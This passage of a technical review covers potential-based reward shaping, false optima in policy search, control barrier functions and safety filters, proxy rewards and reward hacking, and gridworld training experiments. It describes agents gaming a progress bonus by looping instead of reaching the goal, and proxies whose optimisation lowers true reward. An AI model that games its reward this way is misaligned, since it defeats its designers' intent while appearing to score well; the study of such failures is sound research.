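| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.2 (start of the search) | 0.01 | 1.01 | −1.39 |
| 0.5 (right gate) | 0.34 | 1.34 | −1.66 |

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, 2023) proved a version of this for the update that most policy-gradient software uses. The software multiplies the return that follows each action by the action's score, which measures how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with θ. It usually leaves out a discount factor that the true gradient contains, so the update is not exactly the gradient of J. Potential-based shaping still leaves the update's average unchanged. After an action in state s, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s), plus a remainder that vanishes when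 the final potential is zero. Since −Φ(s) does not depend on the action, and the scores of all actions in a state average to zero because their probabilities always sum to 1, the shaping terms add nothing to the average update.

The same identity means that a bad potential cannot create a trap. The straight-line potential has a hollow at (2, 1), but it adds none to J. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, used this to make a language model's advice safe. The model scores a robot's progress, and the scores serve as Φ. They proved that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and checked this on a problem with three states. A hostile potential, up to 20 times as large as the reward, lowered the best return from 0.9 to −5.05 without changing the best policy.

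However, their check departs from Grześ's condition that the final state's potential be zero. With Φ = 1 everywhere, they report a shaped return of 0.71, which is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1. The 0.81 is the final state's discounted potential. Leaving it in did no harm in this problem, but it can in others.

### Policies without false optima

The two-gate trap depends on the narrow choice of policies. To move probability from the right gate to the left one, the robot has to shift its whole bell curve across the empty middle of the wall. If it could instead divide the wall into sections and set the probability of each one freely, the return would be p_left + 0.5 · p_right. This function has no dips, so moving probability to the left gate would increase the return from any starting point.

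This is an instance of Bhandari and Russo's result for policies that can assign any probabilities to the actions in each state. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that if the search adjusts these probabilities directly, a policy where it nearly stops is nearly optimal. They also showed that methods using only the gradient must depend on a suitable spread of starting states, even when the gradient is exact.

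A search without false optima can still be very slow. Many programs use a softmax policy, in which each probability is proportional to the exponential of a parameter. The slope for the left gate's parameter is then p_left(1 − J), which is close to zero if p_left is one in a billion. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, plain gradient ascent on a softmax policy eventually reaches the optimum, but they gave no time limit. A penalty on very small probabilities reduces the time to a polynomial in the size of the problem. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to suit the current policy, comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps.

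Bhandari and Russo extended the result to some policies with few parameters, such as linear controllers for linear systems with quadratic costs. Their theorem requires that the policy class be closed under policy improvement and that the problem of improving a single decision have no false optima. The two-gate problem fails the second condition because its single-decision problem already has two peaks. When both conditions hold, along with suitable starting states and some smoothness requirements, the full problem has no false optima for a shaping term to remove.

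### What shaping changes during training

Shaping helps in many training runs even though it leaves the landscape unchanged, because the identity is about exact expected returns and a learner has only estimates from a limited number of attempts. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) notes, for a robot that learns to run, that potential-based shaping leaves the policy gradients unaffected in theory, but in practice the choice of network and exploration method keeps the agent from reaching the true optimum in a reasonable time.

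One difference is the noise in the sampled gradients. In the two-gate problem, each attempt gives an estimate of the slope, equal to the score 100(x − θ) times the return. At θ = 0.2, the variance of these estimates is 3.2. Shaping with Φ(s₀) = −1 adds 1 to every return, which leaves the average estimate at 0.27 but raises the variance to 116. The learner needs about 44 attempts without shaping, and about 1,600 with it, to reduce the standard error to the size of the slope. A starting potential of 0.065 would reduce the variance slightly, to 2.8. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues proved that shaping can raise the variance, and compared the potential to a baseline, an amount that programs subtract from the return to reduce noise.

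Shaping can also affect exploration. Wiewiora proved that a fixed potential acts like a set of initial values for a learner that chooses actions by their estimated values, so a high potential on the left would make it try the left gate early. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that whether the agent can use this guidance depends on its own initial values and on the task reward. The paper also finds that continuous potentials cannot always give good steps a positive shaping reward and bad steps a negative one. Discounting can cause this when steps are short. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, a robot 4 metres away receives a shaping reward of 0.01 for a step of 3 centimetres in the wrong direction.

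The two-gate robot draws its headings from a fixed distribution, so the potential does not affect where its first attempts land. A wider distribution would help the robot more. With a spread of 0.5 instead of 0.1, J has only one peak, near θ = −0.41, so gradient ascent from 0.2 moves left. If the designer then narrows the spread to 0.1, the search continues to −0.5 without any change to the reward.

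Bootstrapping can make a potential affect learning even where it has no effect on the exact gradient. Many learners update before an attempt ends, using a critic, which is a learned estimate of the return still to come. Suppose the critic of the two-gate robot starts at zero and γ is close to 1. After the first step, the robot has received γΦ(x) + 1 in shaping, and its critic does not yet predict the deduction in the second step. The average update at θ = 0.2 then follows a slope of about 0.27 − 2 = −1.73, so the robot turns left. If it passes θ = 0.009 before the critic predicts the deduction, it goes on to the better gate.

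This help comes from a temporary error and is not guaranteed. A potential that is high on the right could lead a robot from the better gate's side to the worse gate in the same way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar showed that the effect ends once the critic equals V − Φ, where V is the critic without shaping, because the error at each step is then identical to the unshaped one. This holds exactly only if final states have zero potential and the program handles time limits correctly and does not rescale the rewards.

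### Removing a trap means reordering policies

If a shaping term removes a local optimum from J, then some neighbouring policy that had a lower return than the policy at that optimum must now have a return at least as high. The term has therefore changed the order of two policies, which potential-based shaping never does. By the converse theorem, the same term then makes the best policy suboptimal for some environment and task reward. So no shaping term can both remove a local optimum and guarantee that the best policy stays optimal for all tasks.

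The bonus −2|x + 0.5| in the table leaves a single peak, at θ = −0.5, so the search from 0.2 now reaches the better gate. But it ranks θ = 0, which misses both gates, above θ = 0.5. If the gates' rewards were swapped, the best policy with the bonus would still aim left and earn 0.34 instead of the 0.68 available at the right gate. A programmer can create such a bonus by accident by forgetting to set the potential to zero at the end of an attempt.

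Knowledge of the task can restore the guarantee. If the designer knows that the left gate gives a larger reward than the right, the bonus cannot move the optimum to the wrong gate. To be sure the bonus removes the trap, the designer also has to know that the right gate's reward is less than about 0.56, since a higher reward would create a second peak despite the bonus.

Another option is to fade the bonus out, as Behboudian and colleagues did with advice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes their method as guaranteeing policy invariance by the end of training. Fading the bonus guarantees which policy is best at the end, but the search may not have reached that policy. In the two-gate problem, by the time the bonus disappears, the robot is at −0.5, a peak of the task's own landscape. With the payments swapped, removing the bonus makes the right gate the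 best choice again, but the search stays at the left one.

Shortening the horizon is a more systematic way to use task knowledge. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that potential-based shaping need not speed up learning, because the algorithm still tries to work out the distant consequences of each action. In their robot simulations, it even did worse than no shaping with one common algorithm. Their own method starts from a heuristic h, a guess at V*, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent receives

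r + (1 − λ)γh(s')

for each step and discounts by λγ instead of γ. With γ = 0.9, the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10 steps. At λ = 0.5 it shrinks to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8, and h stands in for the rewards beyond it.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the agent's loss on the original task is the sum of two parts. One comes from solving the shorter problem imperfectly, and the other, the bias, from solving the wrong problem. If h equals V*, the bias is zero for every λ. If h differs from V* by at most ε, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

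ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5 this is about 30ε, so an error of 0.01 in the heuristic can cause a loss of up to 0.3. The method gradually raises λ to 1 during training, which restores the original problem.

With a shorter horizon, a false minimum can move the optimum. In the five-by-four room with one gap, if h is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the best policy at λ = 0 is to reduce that distance, so a robot at (2, 1) pushes against the wall forever. Pushing has a higher discounted total than walking through the gap until λ reaches about 0.78. With this heuristic, the designer can therefore cut the horizon from 10 steps to no less than about 3.4.

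An upper bound on V* is enough for a different kind of guarantee, one that limits how much the learner must explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ and a factor β such that V* never exceeds βṼ. Their learner adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, scales it by Ṽ, and caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ. Suppose a junction is worth 0.6 and Ṽ is 0.2 at the entrance to an unrewarded side corridor. With β = 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 0.3, so the learner stops entering it after a few visits and never has to explore the states behind it. In a maze that starts between two corridors, this can rule out half of the states.

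The bonus shrinks as the learner gathers data, so the task's own reward determines the learner's final behaviour. But if β is too small, the corridor may really be worth more than 0.3, and the learner may give up the best route. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues therefore tested a version that chooses β from several candidates during training. It did about as well as one given β in advance, except when the estimate was very poor.

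### A wrong task reward stays wrong

Policy invariance preserves the optimal policy for the reward the designer wrote, whether or not that reward describes what the designer wanted. Suppose the robot should use the right gate, but someone swapped the rewards for the two gates. A potential that peaks at the right gate, however high, leaves the left gate ahead by 0.34. The potential may still make a value-based learner try the right gate first. A designer who watches only the early attempts could then conclude that the reward is correct, although the learner will switch to the left gate once its estimates improve.

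A conventional reward can be slightly wrong in the same way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Abel and colleagues accepted only two policies, both very cautious. Next to the fire, these policies choose a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire makes other policies optimal, and over 50 runs the agents' policies remained slightly different from the accepted ones. Potential-based shaping would preserve that difference. When Abel and colleagues instead computed a reward from the two accepted policies, the agents learned those policies.

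Some tasks have no correct Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between two states with the same two actions in each. The designer accepts policies that take different actions in the two states and rejects those that take the same action in both. Suppose a Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, and that the agent visits both states under either of them. One policy takes action 1 in the first state and the other takes action 2 there, so both actions must be optimal in that state, and likewise in the second. Taking action 1 in both states is then optimal too, although the designer rejects that policy.

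If no Markov reward can express the intended task, adding a shaping term F(s, a, s') can't change that, because the sum of two Markov rewards is also a Markov reward. The designer has to change the description of the state, for example by recording the agent's first action so that a reward can penalise repeating it.

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no matching reward, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a reward can express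 tasks in three further classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Abel and colleagues gave an algorithm for designers who know the environment. It constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It can also look for a single reward that works in several environments, but sometimes there is none, even when each environment has a suitable reward of its own. In that case, a designer who is unsure which of those environments the agent will face can't choose a reward that is sure to express the task.

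## Proofs about safety penalties, safety constraints and proxy rewards

A designer who wants a robot to reach its goal safely can put the safety requirement in the potential, the task reward, or a constraint on the controller. A small example shows how much the choice matters.

A robot starts near a staircase and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The short route takes three steps. The second leads onto a ledge, and the third ends at the goal with probability 0.8 and at the bottom of the stairs with probability 0.2. The long route takes ten steps, and the last ends in a fall with probability 0.05 and otherwise reaches the goal. The attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls, but the robot can also wait at the start forever. With γ = 0.9 and no penalty, the expected return is 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 for the short route, 0.9⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 0.368 for the long route, and 0 for waiting.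 The best policy is therefore to take the short route, even though it has the higher risk of a fall.

### A penalty in the potential

Suppose the designer sets Φ = −30 on the ledge and 0 everywhere else. The step onto the ledge then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−30) = −27. The next step earns +30, whether the robot reaches the goal or falls, because both outcomes end the attempt and have zero potential. One step of discounting reduces the +30 to +27, which cancels the −27. The short route therefore still returns 0.648, which is 0.28 more than the long one, and the result would be the same for any other value of Φ on the ledge.

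The designer might instead set Φ = −30 at the bottom of the stairs. If a fall did not end the attempt and the robot lay there forever, it would lose 27 on falling and then gain 0.9 × (−30) + 30 = 3 at every later step. Discounted to the moment of the fall, these later rewards add up to 27, which cancels the loss.

If a fall ends the attempt, Grześ's condition requires the potential at the bottom of the stairs to be zero. Leaving it at −30 makes falling worse by 27, but the shaping term is then no longer policy-invariant and acts as a penalty in the task reward.

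A penalty in the potential can still change how often a robot falls while it is learning, as the next section's experiments with lava show.

### A penalty in the task reward

If the task reward itself includes −C for a fall, the returns become

short route: 0.81 × (0.8 − 0.2C)

long route: 0.387 × (0.95 − 0.05C)

and waiting still returns 0.

| Penalty C | Short route | Long route | Waiting | Best policy |
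|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0 | Short route |
| 5 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0 | Long route |
| 30 | −4.21 | −0.21 | 0 | Waiting |

The short route is best when the penalty C is below about 1.96. When C is above 19, the robot never leaves the start. Only a penalty between these limits produces the behaviour the designer wanted, and potential-based shaping cannot change either limit.

The upper limit on C depends on a risk that the designer may not know well. If the long route ends in a fall with probability p, waiting becomes best once C exceeds (1 − p)/p. A designer who believes that p is 0.05 might choose C = 15, but if p is really 0.1, the limit is 9 and the robot waits. The limits also depend on the rest of the reward. A penalty of 0.1 for every step, including steps spent waiting, raises the lower and upper limits to about 4.6 and 37, so C = 3 would again make the robot take the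 ledge.

### Control barrier functions

Limiting the probability of a fall removes the need to choose C. However, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) remark in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. With a limit of 4%, for example, the best policy in the staircase problem takes the long route four times out of five and otherwise waits, because the risk of a fall on even the long route is slightly above the limit.

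That limit concerns an average over many attempts. A control barrier function constrains the motion at every moment. It is a smooth function h of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the safe states and has a nonzero slope wherever h = 0. In every safe state, some available input must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so the condition does not let h fall any further. Deeper inside, h may fall, but more and more slowly as the edge approaches.

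Suppose a robot moves along a line with a staircase at x = 0, with h = x and α(h) = h. The robot may approach the stairs at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres away, and not at all at the edge. If a continuous controller with unique trajectories always obeys the condition, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, however large the reward outside it.

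This guarantee depends on finding both h and a controller. De Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, call a barrier function strict if there is always an input that satisfies the condition with > in place of ≥. When the input enters the equations of motion linearly and has no size limit, a smooth safe controller always exists for a strict barrier function. If the barrier function is not strict, there may be no continuous safe controller.

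### Brockett's condition

In 1983, Roger Brockett published a necessary condition for continuous feedback to bring a system to rest at a chosen point. Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u the input. If a continuously differentiable law u(x) makes the point stable and attracting, then every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction, must equal f(x, u) for some state and input. Kvalheim and Koditschek note that the law need only be continuous if the resulting trajectories are unique.

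A wheeled vehicle that cannot move sideways fails the test. Its position (x, y) and heading θ follow

ẋ = v cos θ, ẏ = v sin θ, θ̇ = ω,

where the driver chooses the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. Suppose the vehicle has to park at the origin with heading 0. Only its behaviour near that state matters, so it is enough to consider headings within 45 degrees of 0. Now take the velocity (0, ε, 0), a slow slide to the side without turning. The first component requires v = 0, because cos θ is not zero at these headings, but then ẏ is also zero instead of ε. No continuous law that depends only on the current position and heading can therefore park the vehicle reliably.

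A driver can still park a car by moving back and forth while steering. Brockett's theorem showed that a system which can reach every nearby state may have no stabilising feedback law, contrary to what many researchers believed at the time.

Todorovski, Kim and Krstić (2025), in *Modular Design of Strict Control Lyapunov Functions for Global Stabilization*, avoid the obstruction by describing the vehicle with three coordinates: its distance from the target, its bearing from the target, and the angle between its heading and the line to the target. Smooth control laws in these coordinates can park the vehicle from every starting state except those at the target's position, where the angles are undefined. In ordinary coordinates, these laws are still discontinuous, notably along a half-line that ends at the target. Among the alternatives, time-varying laws are sensitive to delays and often cause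 oscillations, and laws that switch between modes often make the vehicle zigzag.

### From a parking spot to a safe set

Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's test from single points to whole sets and then to safety. They replaced the single velocity with a velocity field Z, which assigns a velocity to each state, because "the same velocity everywhere" has no general meaning on a curved space. Suppose a continuous control law with unique trajectories makes the system move from the boundary of a bounded safe set straight into its interior, and the set's Euler characteristic χ is not zero. Then for every sufficiently small Z, there must be a safe state where the system can produce the velocity that Z assigns there. One aim was to keep engineers from wasting computing time searching for barrier functions that cannot exist.

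De Sa and Ames reached similar conditions for barrier functions with more elementary tools and without assuming unique trajectories. Their argument has four steps.

1. Assume that a continuous controller obeys the barrier condition on a bounded safe set with χ ≠ 0. On the boundary, the motion then points inwards or along the edge.
2. Subtract a velocity field Z that leaves this true. If the motion points strictly inwards, any sufficiently small Z works. If it may run along the edge, Z must not point inwards there.
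3. By the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the remaining motion is zero at some safe state.
4. At that state, the controller's input produces exactly the velocity Z.

If the system cannot produce Z anywhere in the safe set, there is no such controller.

One of their examples is a system in the plane that moves with velocity x + u, where u must always have length 1, like a motor that never switches off. The safe set is the disc of radius 1, with χ = 1. On the edge, the input u = −x cancels the outward drift, so h = 1 − |x|² satisfies the definition of a barrier function. But producing the velocity Z = x, which points outwards on the edge, would require u = 0, which is not allowed. Although every point of the disc has a safe input, no continuous rule can select one at each point.

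For the vehicle, let Z be a slow slide at right angles to its heading, which it cannot produce in any state. Suppose its safe set is a parking bay with headings limited to within 45 degrees of the target. With the corners rounded, this set is a solid block in x, y and θ, so χ = 1 and no strict barrier function exists for it. If the bay allows every heading, χ = 0 and the theorem does not apply. A simpler argument still applies, because a vehicle alongside a wall and parallel to it cannot move directly away from it.

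De Sa and Ames give a similar example, a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes. It has no strict barrier function for any safe set of orientations with χ ≠ 0, such as the set of orientations within 30 degrees of a target.

A vehicle inside the bay can still stay safe by standing still, which satisfies the non-strict condition there. But the theorem rules out a continuous controller that would also drive the vehicle back in after a small disturbance pushed it out.

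### Where safety filters stop a robot

Engineers often add a barrier function to a controller that already works without obstacles. The result is a safety filter, which replaces any command that violates the barrier condition with the closest command that meets it. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied filters whose original controller reaches the goal from any starting point when there are no obstacles. They assumed a strict barrier function and a goal inside the safe set.

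They proved that the filter can create new resting points only on the boundary of the safe set. For a robot that can move equally well in every direction, these are the places where the original command points straight into an obstacle, so removing the forbidden part of the velocity leaves the robot with no velocity at all. The designer's choice of h or α for the safe set does not affect where these points are, so retuning either one cannot remove them.

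Suppose the original controller drives the robot straight toward the goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance. Then, as with Rimon and Koditschek's formula at large k, a resting point is a saddle if the obstacle's radius of curvature is smaller than the distance to the goal, and attracts the robot if the radius is larger. The table uses the same disc (radius 0.5) and ellipse (0.5 thick and 2 long) as before, with the goal at (−2, 0).

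| Obstacle at the origin | Resting points with the filter | Resting points with Rimon and Koditschek's formula, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Saddle at (0.5, 0) | Saddle at (1.19, 0) |
| Ellipse | Attracting point at (0.25, 0), saddles at (0.13, ±0.85) | False minimum at (1, 0), saddles at (0.11, ±1.69) |

Robots that start anywhere in a large region converge to the attracting point behind the ellipse. If h is the distance to the ellipse, this region includes every starting point behind the ellipse whose direction from the goal is less than about 22 degrees from the axis. These robots avoid the obstacle but never reach the goal.

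Mestres and colleagues counted the resting points that the filter creates in the plane, assuming that each is either a saddle or attracting. With one bounded obstacle, there is always one more saddle than there are attracting points. The ellipse fits this rule, with two saddles and one attracting point. With a bounded, connected safe set, they give equal numbers of saddles and attracting points. By the Euler characteristic, each free-standing obstacle adds one more saddle, so this rule also requires a safe set without holes. The five-by-four room has no free-standing obstacle, and with its corners rounded, a robot heading straight for the goal has one attracting point against the inner wall and one saddle on the wall's tip.

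The filter can also create resting points that fill a whole line segment on the boundary. In a three-dimensional example, it makes the robot circle forever on the surface of a ball. In the plane, a linear α with a steep enough slope prevents such cycles. For some linear systems with fewer inputs than dimensions, there are safe sets in which some starting states lead to unbounded motion under every controller.

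In the room with the ellipse, a navigation function would have only harmless saddles or maxima besides the goal, whereas the filter creates an attracting point away from the goal. Mestres and colleagues also give an example with a non-convex obstacle where the filter creates such a point no matter which stabilising linear controller the designer starts with.

By contrast, the designer of a navigation function takes the obstacles into account from the beginning. The function's value is highest on every boundary, so its downhill direction there normally points away from the obstacle. If a filter used this downhill motion as the original command, the command would not point into an obstacle anywhere on the boundary, and the filter would create no resting points. Mestres and colleagues prove a related result for safe sets of the form V ≤ c, where V is a function that the original controller always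 decreases. The filter then never has to intervene.

### When improving a proxy cannot do harm

A designer must know the safe set to use a barrier function, and how large to make the penalty to use a safety penalty. Often the designer has only a proxy, a reward that approximates the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

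One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives the same rewards for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Even the first proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, its expected return is 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen instead, its proxy return falls to 0 while its true return rises to 1.

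Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

This is because the expected return is the sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore has one direction of change in these visit counts that raises its return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies allows that change.

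Restricting attention to policies within a fixed distance of the best return, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not help, because each of these sets contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

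Potential-based shaping passes the test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot repair a hackable proxy. A penalty of the wrong size fails the test. Suppose the true penalty in the staircase problem is 10 and the designer writes 5. A robot that takes the short route three times in ten and the long route otherwise has a return of 0.14 under the proxy and −0.17 under the true reward, while waiting returns 0 under both. The proxy therefore ranks this policy above waiting and the true reward ranks it below, which makes the two rewards hackable. The long route is still the best policy under both, so a learner that finds the proxy's optimum also maximizes the true reward.

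Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They also conclude that a reward describing only a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to the designer's broader aims if the learner can choose among all policies.

### Weaker guarantees for imperfect proxies

One way to relax the definition is to ignore small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, where the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. The paper first proves that, under the same open-set condition, the true and inaccurate models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. The proof also covers Skalse and colleagues' theorem. It requires only that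 the return be a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so the return need not be a weighted sum.

The paper then bounds the size of the reversals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the models' transition probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation, no pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both models as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, this rules out reversals of more than 0.1.

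Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the trained policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy has. Let p be the improvement in the proxy, and let d measure how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy. They proved that the true improvement is at least

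(p − √((1 − r²)d))/r.

Returns here are averages per step, and each improvement is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The number d is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. The new policy may visit only states and actions that the base policy also visits.

With r = 0.8 and p = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement of about 0.19 if d is 2. If d is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer rules out hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty proportional to √d from the proxy return. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, cars trained without the penalty blocked the highway's on-ramps. Their median true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −1,150 with the best version of the penalty.

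The penalty has to apply to visits, not just action probabilities, because a small change in how a policy acts can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities gives a comparable bound in general. In simulated insulin dosing, the policy with such a penalty gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

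Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their lower bound on the true improvement, in the same units, is

rp − √(1 − r²) · √(d − p²).

In the example with d = 2, it equals 0.2, slightly above Laidlaw and colleagues' 0.19. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier penalty. Both bounds require r, which the designer has to estimate without seeing the true reward.

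Another option is to correct the proxy reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired reward has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired reward is therefore not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Passing this weaker test does not ensure that a policy-gradient learner makes progress. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a bad output whose proxy reward is higher than the learner's current average but lower than the best output's. The proxy still ranks the best output first, but the policy can stall near the bad one, slowing the rise in true reward.

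## Training experiments that compare shaping terms

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent in training still has to find that policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of shaping term affects this search. They trained 160 agents that differed only in their reward, their task and how far they could see. They chose the measures and statistical tests for the main comparisons before the runs began.

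### Six rewards on two small grids

Both tasks take place on a nine-by-nine grid, with the start near one corner and the goal near the opposite one. A wall crosses the grid in one task and a line of lava in the other. Each has a single opening, and the layout changes with every attempt. Stepping into lava ends the attempt with no reward. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, with a deduction for each step taken, and each attempt ends after at most 324 steps. The agent can turn or step forward, has no memory, and sees only a square of nearby cells, either seven cells wide (the wide view) or five (the narrow view).

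All agents trained for three million steps with a discount factor of 0.99, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. Some agents received only the task reward. Others also received potential-based shaping, in which the potential Φ was the negative of either the straight-line or the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. A control group received the progress bonus max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)), computed from the straight-line potential. One variant lowered the potential beside the lava, and another added a constant to the shortest-path potential.

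Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested each agent every 20,000 steps on 20 maps it had not trained on. The table gives the area under the resulting success curve, which is roughly the average success rate over training. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

| Reward | Lava, wide view | Lava, narrow view | Wall, wide view | Wall, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
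| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Straight-line potential, lower beside lava | 0.47 (1) | – | – | – |
| Progress bonus | 0.00 (10) | – | 0.00 (10) | – |
| Shortest-path potential plus 1 | – | – | – | 0.61 (2) |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the wide view (p = 0.014) and by 0.34 with the narrow view (p = 0.010). It also beat the task reward alone, by 0.27 with the wide view (borderline, at p = 0.0499) and by 0.35 with the narrow view. The straight-line potential did no better than the task reward alone, and on the wall task with the narrow view it did worse, by 0.12 (p = 0.002).

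The shortest-path potential helped where agents had trouble finding the opening. On the lava task with the wide view, agents trained without shaping died in only 2% of attempts but ran out of time in 22%. They timed out before crossing the lava line in about 19% of all attempts, compared with 23% for agents trained with the straight-line potential and 6% for those trained with the shortest-path potential. On the wall task, agents trained with only the task reward succeeded almost every time by the end of training, so shaping could add little.

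Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They counted the steps from crossing the line to reaching the goal and found no clear difference between the two views, but their estimates were imprecise. For the shortest-path potential on the lava task, the interval ran from 2.5 steps in favour of this idea to 8.2 steps against it. Two opposing effects may cancel out. Because the designer computes the potential from the full map, shaping gives the agent information it cannot see. But the critic must then predict V − Φ from the same small view, which may be harder than predicting V.

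### The bonus that no agent survived

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned either task. The bonus uses the same distances as the straight-line potential, but it never subtracts reward it gave earlier.

Suppose an agent is next to the goal and facing it after 13 steps. Stepping onto the goal earns 0.96 for the task and 0.12 in bonus, a total of 1.08. If the agent instead turns around, walks one cell away and comes back, it earns another 0.12. Each round trip takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around twice. Repeating it until time runs out returns about 1.8 after discounting, so the agent earns more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal.

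The trained agents looped in nearly every test. In training attempts that timed out, the agents collected an undiscounted bonus of 11.0 to 11.5. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells earns at most about 6.4 in 324 steps, so they must have found longer loops, which waste fewer actions on turning.

In this case, the shaping term changed which policy is optimal. The runs with the straight-line potential used the same task rewards and distances, and most of them learned the task.

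### Why agents stepped into lava

Early in training, potential-based shaping made the agents die more often. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Reward | Wide view | Narrow view |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.582 |
| Straight-line potential, lower beside lava | 0.563 | – |
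| Progress bonus | 0.077 | – |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had used the rule that terminal states must have zero potential to predict an increase. Both distance potentials are negative in every non-terminal state, so stepping into lava, which is terminal, raises the potential to zero and earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, that step earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

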